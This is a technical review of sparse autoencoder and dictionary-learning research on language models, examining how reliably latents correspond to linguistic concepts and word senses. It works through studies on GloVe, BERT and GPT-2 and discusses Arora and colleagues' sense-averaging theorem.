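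This latent has high precision for "apostrophe" but not high recall, since the dictionary has separate latents for the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The ablation suggests a narrower label, such as "apostrophe before a likely 's'". Cunningham and colleagues found the latent by searching for one that responded to an apostrophe, so it shows how ablation can refine a label but not how many latents have such clear effects.

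A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, compared probes of BERT's neurons (simple classifiers that read a property off the model's vectors) with experiments that changed the neurons' values. They found that the information a probe can read is not always the information that affects the output. A latent could therefore identify verbs with high precision and recall without affecting how the model handles them.

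In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) start from the weights instead of example texts. They compute which next tokens a latent's direction would promote and check whether these form a coherent group, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice". By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promote such a group, though the exact share depends on thresholds they set by hand. They also tested the prediction by ablation. Removing one of these latents nearly always changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent without a coherent group. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against 0.13 or less for the comparison latents.

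The remaining latents may still be useful. Liu and Deng point out that a latent can affect which tokens the next layer's attention step draws on without promoting any particular word. A latent for a grammatical relation might well work this way, so it could matter a great deal to the model's computation without obviously affecting the next token.

### Baselines with random parts

A good automated score would be weaker evidence if SAEs also got one on an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent from its examples, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted the description.

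The scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings and overlapped for the largest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each input vector with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it occurred. The scores then dropped to near chance.

The likely explanation is that each word in a random network still has its own consistent starting vector, which the layers don't entirely scramble. So an SAE can find a latent for "the" or "boycott", and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, but latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

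This affects some linguistic labels more than others. A latent that responds to one word form could come from the vocabulary alone, but that is a harder way to explain one that responds to "went", "sang" and "walked" but not to "go", "sing" and "walk", or one that responds to "left" only as a verb. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score can't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, though they say explicitly that it doesn't rule this out.

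Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on GloVe vectors, the data that Zhang and colleagues had used, and on random vectors with the same mean and variance but no hidden sparse structure. The difference between the GloVe and random results was smaller than for artificial data built from known sparse features. GloVe vectors may therefore be less cleanly sparse than the tidy lists of top words suggest, although this test used only one random seed.

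Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One version had fixed random dictionary directions, another let the dictionary directions move only slightly from random starting points, and a third had random encoder directions. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

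The slightly movable directions are less random than they sound, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This allows a learned component up to three quarters as long as the random one, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Still, the comparison shows that a latent can get a convincing description when the model itself doesn't use its direction.

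Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. If real hidden states behave similarly, an SAE could miss a rare construction that the model represents.

### Probes and the defence of SAEs

Another standard is whether SAE latents detect a known property better than simpler methods do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those. They compared this with five ordinary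 classifiers trained directly on the model's hidden states.

The researchers then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best. Adding SAE classifiers to the options should help if latents match concepts well. The practitioner would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have fallen slightly. SAEs also gave no average gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression.

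One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with training and testing in different languages. Among the eight most useful latents, one had an automated description about mentions of living rooms, and another had one about scientific equipment. Using only the living-room latent worked slightly better than using all eight. The label was evidently informative, but a latent can also help on the training data for reasons unrelated to the property being detected.

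These results are evidence against the idea that a concept usually has one latent with high precision and recall. If it did, a classifier with a few latents should have been hard to beat, but in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, using more latents generally helped. The results don't show that any particular label is wrong, and because the classifiers used only the last token of each text, the tasks differ considerably from identifying each word's part of speech.

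In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs by distinguishing tasks where the researcher specifies a concept in advance from tasks where the aim is to discover new concepts. The negative results mostly concern the first kind. An SAE's code can't contain more information about a specified concept than the hidden state it came from, so a classifier trained on the hidden state has an advantage. But that classifier can't be used to find a concept nobody had thought to look for. Peng and colleagues cite successes at discovery, such as finding which concepts predict the popularity of news headlines.

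The argument of Peng and colleagues also supports the early work, but only as a source of hypotheses about language. Zhang and colleagues learned their dictionary without specifying in advance concepts such as royalty or kitchenware. But once someone has labelled a direction "past tense", the concept is known, and linguists have plenty of text with the tense of every verb marked. Checking the label's precision and recall is then the kind of task on which SAEs have struggled, so the hypotheses still need testing by other means.

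### Stability across seeds

Even a correctly labeled direction may not reappear if the dictionary is retrained. Arora and colleagues found that their reruns overlapped heavily, but they gave no percentage and didn't say how close a "very close" match was. They did observe that two directions tend to look alike to a human reader when their cosine similarity is above 0.85, and quite different when it is below 0.5.

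Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the overlap for SAEs. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed that set the starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

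Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared.

The contrast with Arora and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Paulo and Belrose used a dictionary 16 times as large, and they found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Arora and colleagues also chose their dictionary size partly because the runs agreed. The type of SAE matters too, since SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 SAEs, had found more than 90% of latents in common.

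Latents without a match often had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", had a partner with a similarity of 0.97 and nearly the same description. These examples show that a latent with a clear label can still be unstable, but not that grammatical latents are generally the stable ones, because Paulo and Belrose picked the examples for their high scores.

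*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Across several models and types of SAE, it finds that the stable latents are mostly responsible for reconstructing the hidden state and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare words or spellings, but together they tend to occupy the same small subspaces in every run. For instance, two runs might learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane.

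In such a case, the linguistic name may apply to the plane rather than to any one direction in it. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar position by grouping factors that were active on the same words. The claim that a model represents adverbs of frequency could then hold across seeds even if the claim that it has one particular direction for them did not.

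## Several senses in one word vector

The claim about word senses was the only early claim about language that came with a theorem. Arora and colleagues argued that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted average of its sense vectors, with each sense weighted by its share of the word's uses. They define the sense vectors by a thought experiment in which someone changes every "tie" in the training text that means clothing to "tie1" and every "tie" that means a drawn match to "tie2", then trains vectors for these two new words while keeping all other vectors fixed.

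### From topics to a weighted average

The argument starts from a model of how text comes about. At each point the text has a topic, which is a vector $c$ with as many numbers as a word vector. The topic drifts slowly, so neighbouring words have nearly the same one. A word is likely to appear if its vector lines up with the topic:

$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(c \cdot v_w)}{Z_c}.$$

Dividing by $Z_c$, the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a word whose product with the topic is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely.

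For the proof, Arora and colleagues simplified the model by replacing the drift with a separate topic for each window of $n$ words. Each topic comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the $n$ words are independent draws given that topic. They also assumed that $Z_c$ is roughly $Z\exp(\|c\|^2)$ for some constant $Z$, which is reasonable if the word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions. The model leaves out word order and grammar.

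There are now two ways to guess a window's topic. From a single word $w$, Bayes' rule gives an expected topic of $(\Sigma^{-1} + 2I)^{-1} v_w$. From all $n$ words, it gives $(\Sigma^{-1} + 2nI)^{-1}$ times the sum of their vectors. The average of the second guess over all windows that contain $w$ has to equal the first. Rearranging gives

$$v_w \approx A\,u_w, \qquad A = n(\Sigma^{-1} + 2I)(\Sigma^{-1} + 2nI)^{-1},$$

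where $u_w$ is the average vector of the words found in windows around $w$. The matrix $A$ is the same for every word.

In the original version of the model, $A$ did nothing and a word's vector was its average context, but real vectors need $A$ to correct that average. If topics have variance $\lambda$ along one of the main axes of their distribution, $A$ multiplies that axis by $(n + 2n\lambda)/(1 + 2n\lambda)$. For windows of $n = 20$ words, this is 14.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 but only 1.05 when $\lambda$ is 10. $A$ therefore gives less relative weight to the directions in which topics vary most, which mainly reflect common words such as "with" and "the". Arora and colleagues saw this when they sorted 1,000 windows containing "access" into five clusters. The words nearest to one cluster's centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied $A$, the nearest words were "access", "accessible",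 "allowing" and "provide".

The averaging step needs only arithmetic. Suppose "tie" occurs in 1,000 windows, 700 about clothing and 300 about drawn matches. Its average context is then 0.7 times the average of the 700 plus 0.3 times the average of the 300. Because $A$ is linear, it keeps these weights:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.7\,v_{\text{tie1}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{tie2}}.$$

### A sense used 2% of the time

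To see what a program could recover from this sum, suppose the two sense vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The vector for "tie" is then $(0.7, 0.3)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the clothing sense and 0.39 to the match sense. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value, so both senses stand out clearly.

If the match sense made up only 2% of uses, the vector would be $(0.98, 0.02)$ and its cosine with that sense would be 0.02, well within the range of chance. Including the rare sense in the sparse code would also help little, reducing the squared error by only 0.0004 out of a total of about 0.96. More text doesn't help, because the weight depends on the sense's share of the word's uses. A sense may occur thousands of times and still go undetected if the word's other senses are far more common.

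In *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of recovering fine distinctions between senses partly to Zipf's law, by which a few senses account for most of a word's uses and the rest are rare.

An earlier version of the paper by Arora and colleagues had a much more generous formula. When two unrelated words merge into one, it gives the rarer a weight of

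$$1 - c\,\ln(1 + 1/r),$$

where $r$ is the rarer word's frequency divided by the commoner one's and $c$ is a small constant. If $c$ were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a 2% sense would get a weight of 0.61, thirty times what the published theorem gives it. Arora and colleagues thought at the time that this logarithm was key to the method's success. The published theorem doesn't contain it, although one passage in the final paper still mentions it. Both formulas rest on idealised assumptions, and they disagree most about the senses that are hardest to find.

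### Atoms that many words share

Even an exact weighted average doesn't determine the vectors that were averaged. The vector $(0.7, 0.3)$ equals $0.7\,(1, 0) + 0.3\,(0, 1)$, but it also equals $0.7\,(1, 0.3) + 0.3\,(0, 0.3)$. Both sums use the same weights, so knowing the weights wouldn't be enough to recover the vectors, and in practice nobody knows the weights. The averaging also isn't specific to senses. If someone sorted the uses of "tie" by decade, its vector would equally be a weighted average of one vector per decade.

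Arora and colleagues therefore rely on atoms shared across the whole vocabulary. In their model, the vectors of "shoe", "jacket" and "tie1" must all align with the clothing topic, so that topic's atom can stand in for the unknown vector of "tie1". An atom useful only for "tie" would be wasted, because the earlier version of the paper gives a vocabulary of 68,430 words, and each atom must help represent about 170 of them on average.

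The drawback is that a topic is less specific than a meaning, so the clothing atom would fit "button" or "sleeve" as well as "tie". Like topics, the atoms also fall under broader headings, such as "food", which covers atoms for drinks, desserts and spices.

The earlier version also reports that about two thirds of the atoms from one run of the algorithm had a near-duplicate in the other runs, with a cosine similarity above 0.85. The journal version leaves this figure out.

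### Testing the theorem and the atoms

Arora and colleagues first checked the linear map. They computed the average context of each word in Wikipedia, using windows of 20 words and giving common words less weight, and fitted $A$ on two thirds of the vocabulary. For the remaining third, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real GloVe vectors, depending on how much text went into the averages, compared with about 0.58 without the map. Some relation was expected because GloVe learns from counts of which words occur together, but such a close fit on words not used to fit $A$ strongly supports the premise that the averaging step depends on.

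The most direct test of the theorem used pseudowords. Arora and colleagues picked random pairs of words and replaced both members of each pair with one invented word throughout the text. They then trained vectors for the invented words, keeping the others fixed. The two "sense" vectors of each invented word were already known, since they were the vectors of the original words. The mean cosine between the trained GloVe vector and the predicted average was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 pairs. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which used up most of the vocabulary. Their own embedding method did about as well with 10 pairs (0.90) but worse with 1,000 (0.72).

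These are high values for 300 dimensions, and they support the theorem for roughly balanced pairs. But a cosine of 0.91 still leaves a component at right angles to the prediction that is about 41% as long as the whole vector, which would hide the contribution of a word with a weight of 0.02. For a pair with a 98/2 split, the predicted average is almost identical to the more common word's own vector, so a good match is not evidence about the rarer word. Random pairs are also more like the unrelated meanings of "bat" than like the closely related senses that fill most of a dictionary entry.

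For real ambiguous words, Arora and colleagues used the same linear map to turn WordNet's definition and example sentences for each sense into a vector. If the theorem holds, the word's vector should lie close to the space that its sense vectors span. The average cosine between the two was 0.72 to 0.76 across three embedding methods, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. This is weaker evidence than the pseudowords provide, because the test allows any set of weights, even weights unrelated to how often each sense occurs. Several passages about "tie" would also probably come fairly close to its vector even if they didn't divide up its senses correctly.

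Arora and colleagues also tested the atoms on a task from SemEval 2010, a shared competition in language processing. The task was to group a word's occurrences by sense without being given a list of senses, and the atoms were competitive with earlier methods that gave each sense its own vector. Arora and colleagues then devised a "police lineup" test using their 200 ambiguous words. The program is given a word and several clusters of related words. Some clusters describe the word's real senses and others describe senses of different words, and the program has to pick out the real ones. Its precision was 65% and its recall 75%. For a word with three or four senses, this means finding two or three of them and wrongly accepting one or two others.

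That was close to the performance of non-native English speakers with 7 to 10 years of English, who were graduate students in science and engineering at American universities. This is a good result for a method that starts from word vectors alone, but the lineup tests only recognition, which is easier than listing senses from scratch.

### Wrong atoms and coarse atoms

Of the five atoms found for "bank" without a lineup, one has "hsbc" and "citibank" among its nearest words, and another has "river" and "tributaries". The other three have neighbours such as "believe" and "why", "masjid" and "bazar", and "occult" and "freemasonry". For "chair", the atoms around "seated" and "committee" make sense, while the one around "urology" and "neurology" could conceivably come from academic chairs. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two for a word are often wrong. Such errors are likely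 because every word gets five atoms, even if it has only two common senses.

They also found that the method worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech. When a sense was missing from the top five atoms, they suggested showing a person the 20 closest atoms, which usually included it. That could help someone compiling a dictionary, but the sparse code itself isn't a complete list of a word's senses.

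A larger dictionary doesn't solve the coarseness problem. Khodak, Arora and colleagues report that the atoms become repetitive once there are more than a few thousand. They needed finer distinctions to build French and Russian versions of WordNet. Their method, "sense purification", takes a word and one of its atoms and searches for a small cluster of words that are close to each other, to the word and to the atom.

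The French word "dalle", a flagstone or slab, shows why the clusters were necessary. Its English translation "flag" has several senses, and the program had to identify which of them "dalle" shares. The best atom for the paving-stone sense was also the best atom for the sense of a signalling flag, which "dalle" doesn't have. The clusters separated the two senses, with words for paving and tiling in one and words for a flame and a pennant in the other. The method could also separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. So word vectors contain finer information about senses than the atoms alone reveal, at least for senses that are common enough.

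### "Apple", "China" and "so"

Zhang and colleagues reported the same kind of separation with their word factors, as in their sum for "apple". The theorem doesn't justify reading the weight of 0.22 on "mobile&IT" as the technology company's share of all uses of the word, because it concerns the vectors of the senses. A word factor is instead a direction of fixed length that the whole vocabulary shares, and the sparsity penalty has shrunk its activation.

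The vector for "China" has a factor for "ware", whose top words include "porcelain", "teapot" and "saucer". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which ignored capital letters and so treated the country and the crockery as one word type. This in effect created a pseudoword like the ones in Arora and colleagues' experiment, and dictionary learning found both parts of it. Similarly, "so" has a factor for German words such as "doch" and "aber". Zhang and colleagues suspect that the English text contained some German, which also has the word "so".

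But "China" also has a "country" factor and a "Chinese" factor, which covers names of provinces and cities. Both apply whenever the word means the country, so they are not separate senses. Other country names also combine a general factor with a specific one. A sparse code therefore adds up both alternative senses, only one of which applies at a time, and properties that apply together, and the activations don't distinguish the two cases. The researcher who names the factors has to decide which ones are separate senses.

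### Two meanings of "superposition"

Arora and colleagues described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" within its vector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. But they define superposition differently, as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is roughly a property of the input that has its own direction.

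"Toy Models of Superposition" trains a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. If the features are usually present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest. If each feature is rarely present, the network represents more of them by using directions that aren't all at right angles. An active feature then looks like slight activity in others, but a ReLU with a negative bias can filter this out when it is small, and the features rarely interfere with one another because they are rarely present together.

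The average for "tie" has a different cause, which is that the training method allows only one vector per word form. It would arise even in a language with only two meanings and 300 dimensions to spare. Conversely, a network could pack five features into two dimensions even if its data contained no ambiguous words.

Another difference is that the features present in the small network change from one input to the next, and the network can usually identify them, whereas the vector for "tie" contains the same 70/30 mixture every time. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) calls this mixture a classical convex combination, meaning that the weights are positive and add up to 1, and points out that it summarises a word over the whole text without identifying the sense of any one occurrence.

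The confusion is understandable, since Arora and colleagues' atoms do fit the later definition of superposition. About 2,000 directions share a 300-dimensional space, and each word uses only a few. Their paper also uses "superposition" for both the theorem about averaging and the dictionary of atoms. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) still lists "tie" as evidence of superposition, alongside SAE results from language models.

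A neuron that responds to "bank" both as a lender and as a riverside may be packing two unrelated concepts together, or it may simply respond to the word form. Researchers measuring superposition need to distinguish these cases. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that share a word but not a meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not a word, using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Some of what looks like superposition is therefore due to shared word forms.

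Bricken and colleagues give another reason why a neuron may respond to unrelated things. Their example has one on/off neuron and four features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours a neuron that responds to two, even though there is no superposition.

Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. both used SAEs to recover features that a network had packed into too few dimensions, which is what Elhage et al. mean by superposition. Bricken et al. cite the work on word vectors only as earlier dictionary learning. The SAE method does not depend on the averaging theorem, so its successes and failures are not evidence for or against the theorem.

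### The input embeddings of GPT-style models

A GPT-style model also begins with one vector per token type, so these vectors are a natural place to look for the same averaging. But *Aligned at the Start* (2024) notes that word2vec and GloVe vectors are trained separately, while a language model learns its input vectors together with all its layers. The weighted average follows from the premise that a word's vector is a linear function of its average context, and nothing requires this of a language model's input vectors. The later layers can use context to adjust whatever the input vector contains.

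According to *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024), the nearest neighbours of a transformer's input vector for "rock" include both geological and musical terms, which suggests that the vector blends the two senses. The paper cautions that little is known about what these vectors encode, and that it remains to be seen whether the findings of another study, on static vectors, carry over to transformers.

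Ait Hou and Hwa also measured input vectors, but only as a baseline. They computed how much more overlap comes from a shared word than from a shared meaning, as a fraction of the full range from unrelated words to identical ones. For input vectors, this was 0.71 to 0.88 across models. A word has the same input vector in every sense, so the figure mainly reflects how far apart synonyms are, and it would be the same whether or not the vector was an average of senses. They also conclude from it that the effect of word form on neurons is not merely inherited from the input. But by their own criterion the neurons would have to exceed the baseline, and in GPT-2 the value falls from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers. That looks more like an effect inherited from the input that the model gradually reduces.

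The theorem has good support for GloVe and similar vectors, mainly for common senses, but no one appears to have tested it on the input embeddings of GPT-style models. Repeating the pseudoword test on such a model would be simple at a small scale. It would mean merging random pairs of tokens in the training text, training the model again, and comparing each merged token's input vector with the average of the two originals. The other input vectors would have to stay fixed, as they did in the GloVe experiment, because two training runs may arrange their vectors differently.

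## Separating senses in context and across layers

A static word vector can at most blend the word's senses. Each hidden state belongs to a single occurrence of a word, so dictionary learning on hidden states can support the stronger claim that an element is active when the word has one sense and inactive when it has another.

Read strictly, this requires the activation to be zero whenever the word has a different sense. A looser reading requires only a threshold above which most occurrences of the word have the sense in question and below which most don't. Neither reading specifies whether the element responds to other words. An element for the departing sense of "left" might respond only to "left", or it might also respond to "departed" and "exited", in which case it represents a meaning.

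### The factor for "left"

Yun and colleagues reported that transformer factors whose activations peak in BERT's early layers usually correspond to one meaning of one word. Their main example is factor 30. At layer 0, its top-activating examples mix several uses of "left", including a man who left his family, a left hand and the left wing of a party. At layer 2, most of them are about leaving, though they still include "what was left of this tropical depression". By layer 4, the 1,000 largest activations all fall on "left" in the sense of leaving.

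The mixture at layer 0 is expected, because layer 0 is most likely the input to the first layer, before attention has brought in any context. This makes it a useful control, since any separation at layer 4 has to come from the rest of the sentence.

Yun and colleagues measured the separation using the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word. They compared the factor's activation on "left" as a verb with its activation on every other "left". The averages were the same at layer 0, differed at layer 2 and differed more at layer 4, where a threshold on the activation alone nearly separated the two groups. They then fitted a logistic regression to the layer 4 activations and compared its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with those of two part-of-speech taggers.

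| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on factor 30 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |

These scores are good evidence for the looser reading of the claim, at least for this word, but weaker evidence that the factor is better than a tagger. The factor beat two classifiers trained on labelled data, but Yun and colleagues' logistic regression also used labelled data, all of it for "left". The taggers have to choose among many tags for any word in the language. The regression had only two numbers to fit, which left little room to overfit, but it could set its cut-off to suit the Brown corpus, including any tagging conventions that an outside tagger doesn't share.

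The lead over the fine-tuned BERT is also tiny, at 0.2 points. A word like "left" probably occurs a few hundred times in a million words, so this lead would amount to about one error. A more informative baseline would be the same logistic regression fitted to BERT's 768 original coordinates, or to the single best one. That would show how much the dictionary adds to what is already easy to read from the hidden state.

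"Left" is also an easy case because its senses differ in part of speech. A subject before the word or an object after it usually shows that it is a verb, whereas the two main senses of "bank" are both nouns and only the topic distinguishes them.

The part-of-speech labels also don't isolate the sense that the test was meant to check. Annotators would normally tag "left" as a verb form in "what was left of this tropical depression" and in another example about bankers who were "left broke", but nothing departs in either. A factor that responded only to departures would miss such cases and have lower recall. Factor 30 found 95.8% of the verbs, so "'left' as a verb" may be a more accurate label than "leaving, exiting".

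In another respect, the published label is too broad. The factor's 1,000 largest activations all fall on "left", so it seems to represent one use of that word rather than departure in general. It may respond weakly to "departed", but that would not show in the top 1,000. By contrast, Arora and colleagues' clothing atom was shared by "tie", "shoe" and "jacket".

Yun and colleagues list similar factors for "mind" as a noun, "park" as a personal name and "light" as the thing that makes objects visible, but they give no scores for these, so the quantitative evidence for senses in BERT comes from a single word. Some of the printed examples also don't fit. One of the three for "light" is a light-brown Volkswagen, and one of the three for "park" is the band Linkin Park.

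### Sense vectors built from sparse codes

Berend (2020) had already run a much broader test in *Sparsity Makes Sense*, using sparse codes of contextual word vectors for part-of-speech tagging and word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. The dictionary learning was much like that of Zhang and colleagues, but with 3,000 elements and a penalty of 0.05.

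The method then connects elements to senses by counting. In text where annotators have marked each word's sense, it records how often each element is active on each sense. It turns these counts into pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a sense $s$ and an active element $j$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(s, j) = \log \frac{P(s, j)}{P(s)\,P(j)}.$$

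Suppose, with invented figures, that an element is active on 2% of all words but on 40% of the uses of "bank" to mean a lender. The ratio is 20, so the element's score for that sense is about 3.0. If it is active on only 1% of the uses that mean a riverbank, its score for that sense is about −0.7. To classify a new "bank", the method multiplies each activation in the word's code by the element's score for each sense, adds up the results for each sense, and picks the sense with the highest total. An activation of 0.5 on this element would add 1.5 to the lender total and subtract 0.35 from the riverbank total.

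*Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2023) applied the method with the same settings to the last four layers of the larger, 24-layer BERT. On English text, F-scores ranged from 76.2 to 77.9 for the sparse codes, depending on the layer, and from 73.6 to 74.9 for the original dense vectors. With XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, the ranges were 70.1 to 74.5 for sparse codes and 64.5 to 69.3 for dense vectors.

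The gain is consistent, but part of it may come from counting with mutual information rather than from sparsity. For the dense vectors, Berend instead averaged the vectors for each sense and chose the sense with the nearest average, so the two sets of scores differ in how senses are represented as well as in the vectors.

This is much better evidence than a single-word example that sparse codes of BERT's hidden states carry usable information about senses. It doesn't support one element per sense, because WordNet has far more senses than the dictionary's 3,000 elements and the method adds up evidence from all the active elements. A sense here is a pattern across several elements, most of which presumably contribute to many other senses too.

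Berend also applied the English dictionary to 17 other languages. A linear map, fitted on pairs of translated words, moved the hidden states of a Basque or Hungarian model into the space of the English one, so that the English dictionary and sense scores could be used on them. Sparse codes and the switch to language-specific models together raised the average F-score from 62.0 to 68.5. The map places German "Glas" close to English "glass", so even an element tied to that single English word could respond to its translation. The results therefore don't show that the elements represent meanings independently of spelling.

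### A benchmark of 1,112 sentence pairs

The most direct test of SAEs on word senses is the benchmark by Minegishi and colleagues, whose pairs for "space" and "ball" illustrated the effect of reading from left to right. It has 1,112 sentence pairs taken from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. Every target word is a single token in GPT-2 small.

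For each sentence in a pair, Minegishi and colleagues find the latent with the largest activation at the target word. If it is the same latent in both sentences, they count the pair as predicted to have the same meaning. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs whose strongest latents match, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs whose strongest latents differ. They score three publicly available SAEs this way. The last row of the table gives the scores for answering "same" every time.

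| SAE trained on | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| (Always "same") | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The SAE for GPT-2 separates some senses. The two uses of a word shared their strongest latent in 94% of same-meaning pairs, compared with 62% of different-meaning pairs. The SAE for Gemma hardly distinguished the two kinds of pair, with corresponding figures of 74% and 70%. The SAEs for Gemma and Pythia both have a lower F1 than the constant answer.

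Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small, by default using layer 4 and sentences from Word-in-Context itself. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with about 6,000 latents to 0.67 with about 49,000, and doubling the number again didn't help.

They then compared the standard ReLU design with TopK and with JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. These two alternatives had become popular because they rebuild hidden states more accurately for a given level of sparsity. On the sense pairs, ReLU nevertheless came first with an F1 of 0.76 at layer 4. The JumpReLU versions scored 0.66 and 0.67, and the TopK versions between 0.62 and 0.66. (The ReLU figures for F1 and recall imply an accuracy of 0.72, above any in the accuracy comparison, so the two sets of results probably come from different training runs.)

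Only the ReLU result is clearly better than the constant answer. The better JumpReLU version had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so nearly every pair had the same strongest latent regardless of meaning. The order of JumpReLU and TopK is therefore weak evidence about senses. None of these SAEs was very sparse. The ReLU version averaged 531 active latents for a hidden state of 768 numbers, the JumpReLU versions had more than 700, and TopK had between 96 and 384. The ranking might well change with the few dozen active latents that many other SAEs use.

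Specificity increased with depth from about layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Minegishi and colleagues infer that the model works out the meaning of an ambiguous word gradually, which would agree with what happened to "left" in BERT. But specificity rises whenever the strongest latent changes more often, for any reason. They note that an SAE with random activations would have a specificity of almost exactly 1 and an accuracy of 0.5. Between layers 4 and 6 the recall of the ReLU SAE fell from 0.90 to 0.81, so its strongest latent also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same. Accuracy, which counts both kinds of pair, was 0.66 at layer 4 and 0.64 at layer 6 for SAEs of the default size. Their finding that SAEs trained on attention output had the highest specificity is ambiguous in the same way, because those SAEs also had a lower F1.

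### What the prompt template changes

Minegishi and colleagues follow each sentence with "The [target word] means" and take the vector from the target word in this added phrase. In the sentence about the ball that rolls into a corner pocket, the model has already processed "rolled" and "pocket" when it reaches the second "ball", so its attention can draw on them.

This removes the disadvantage GPT-2 would otherwise have compared with BERT. The whole sentence was available, so a lack of context can't explain the low specificity. By layer 4, however, the model has had only a few attention steps to bring that context to the repeated word.

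The template also puts the target word in an unusual position. "Ball" appears in a phrase that introduces a definition, and a latent that is useful there need not be active in ordinary text. The template puts every target word where a noun belongs, which is most awkward for verbs, as in "The save means". The phrase itself therefore lacks the grammatical cues that make "left" easy to disambiguate, and the model has to get them from the earlier sentence.

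The benchmark also relies on the strongest latent. A latent for the word form "ball" might have the largest activation in both sentences while weaker latents distinguish the dance from the billiard ball. The benchmark would count this as a failure, although a classifier that used all the activations could separate the senses perfectly. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning. Their criterion is stricter than the one for factor 30, which only had to be more active on verbs than on other uses, even if a dozen other factors were stronger.

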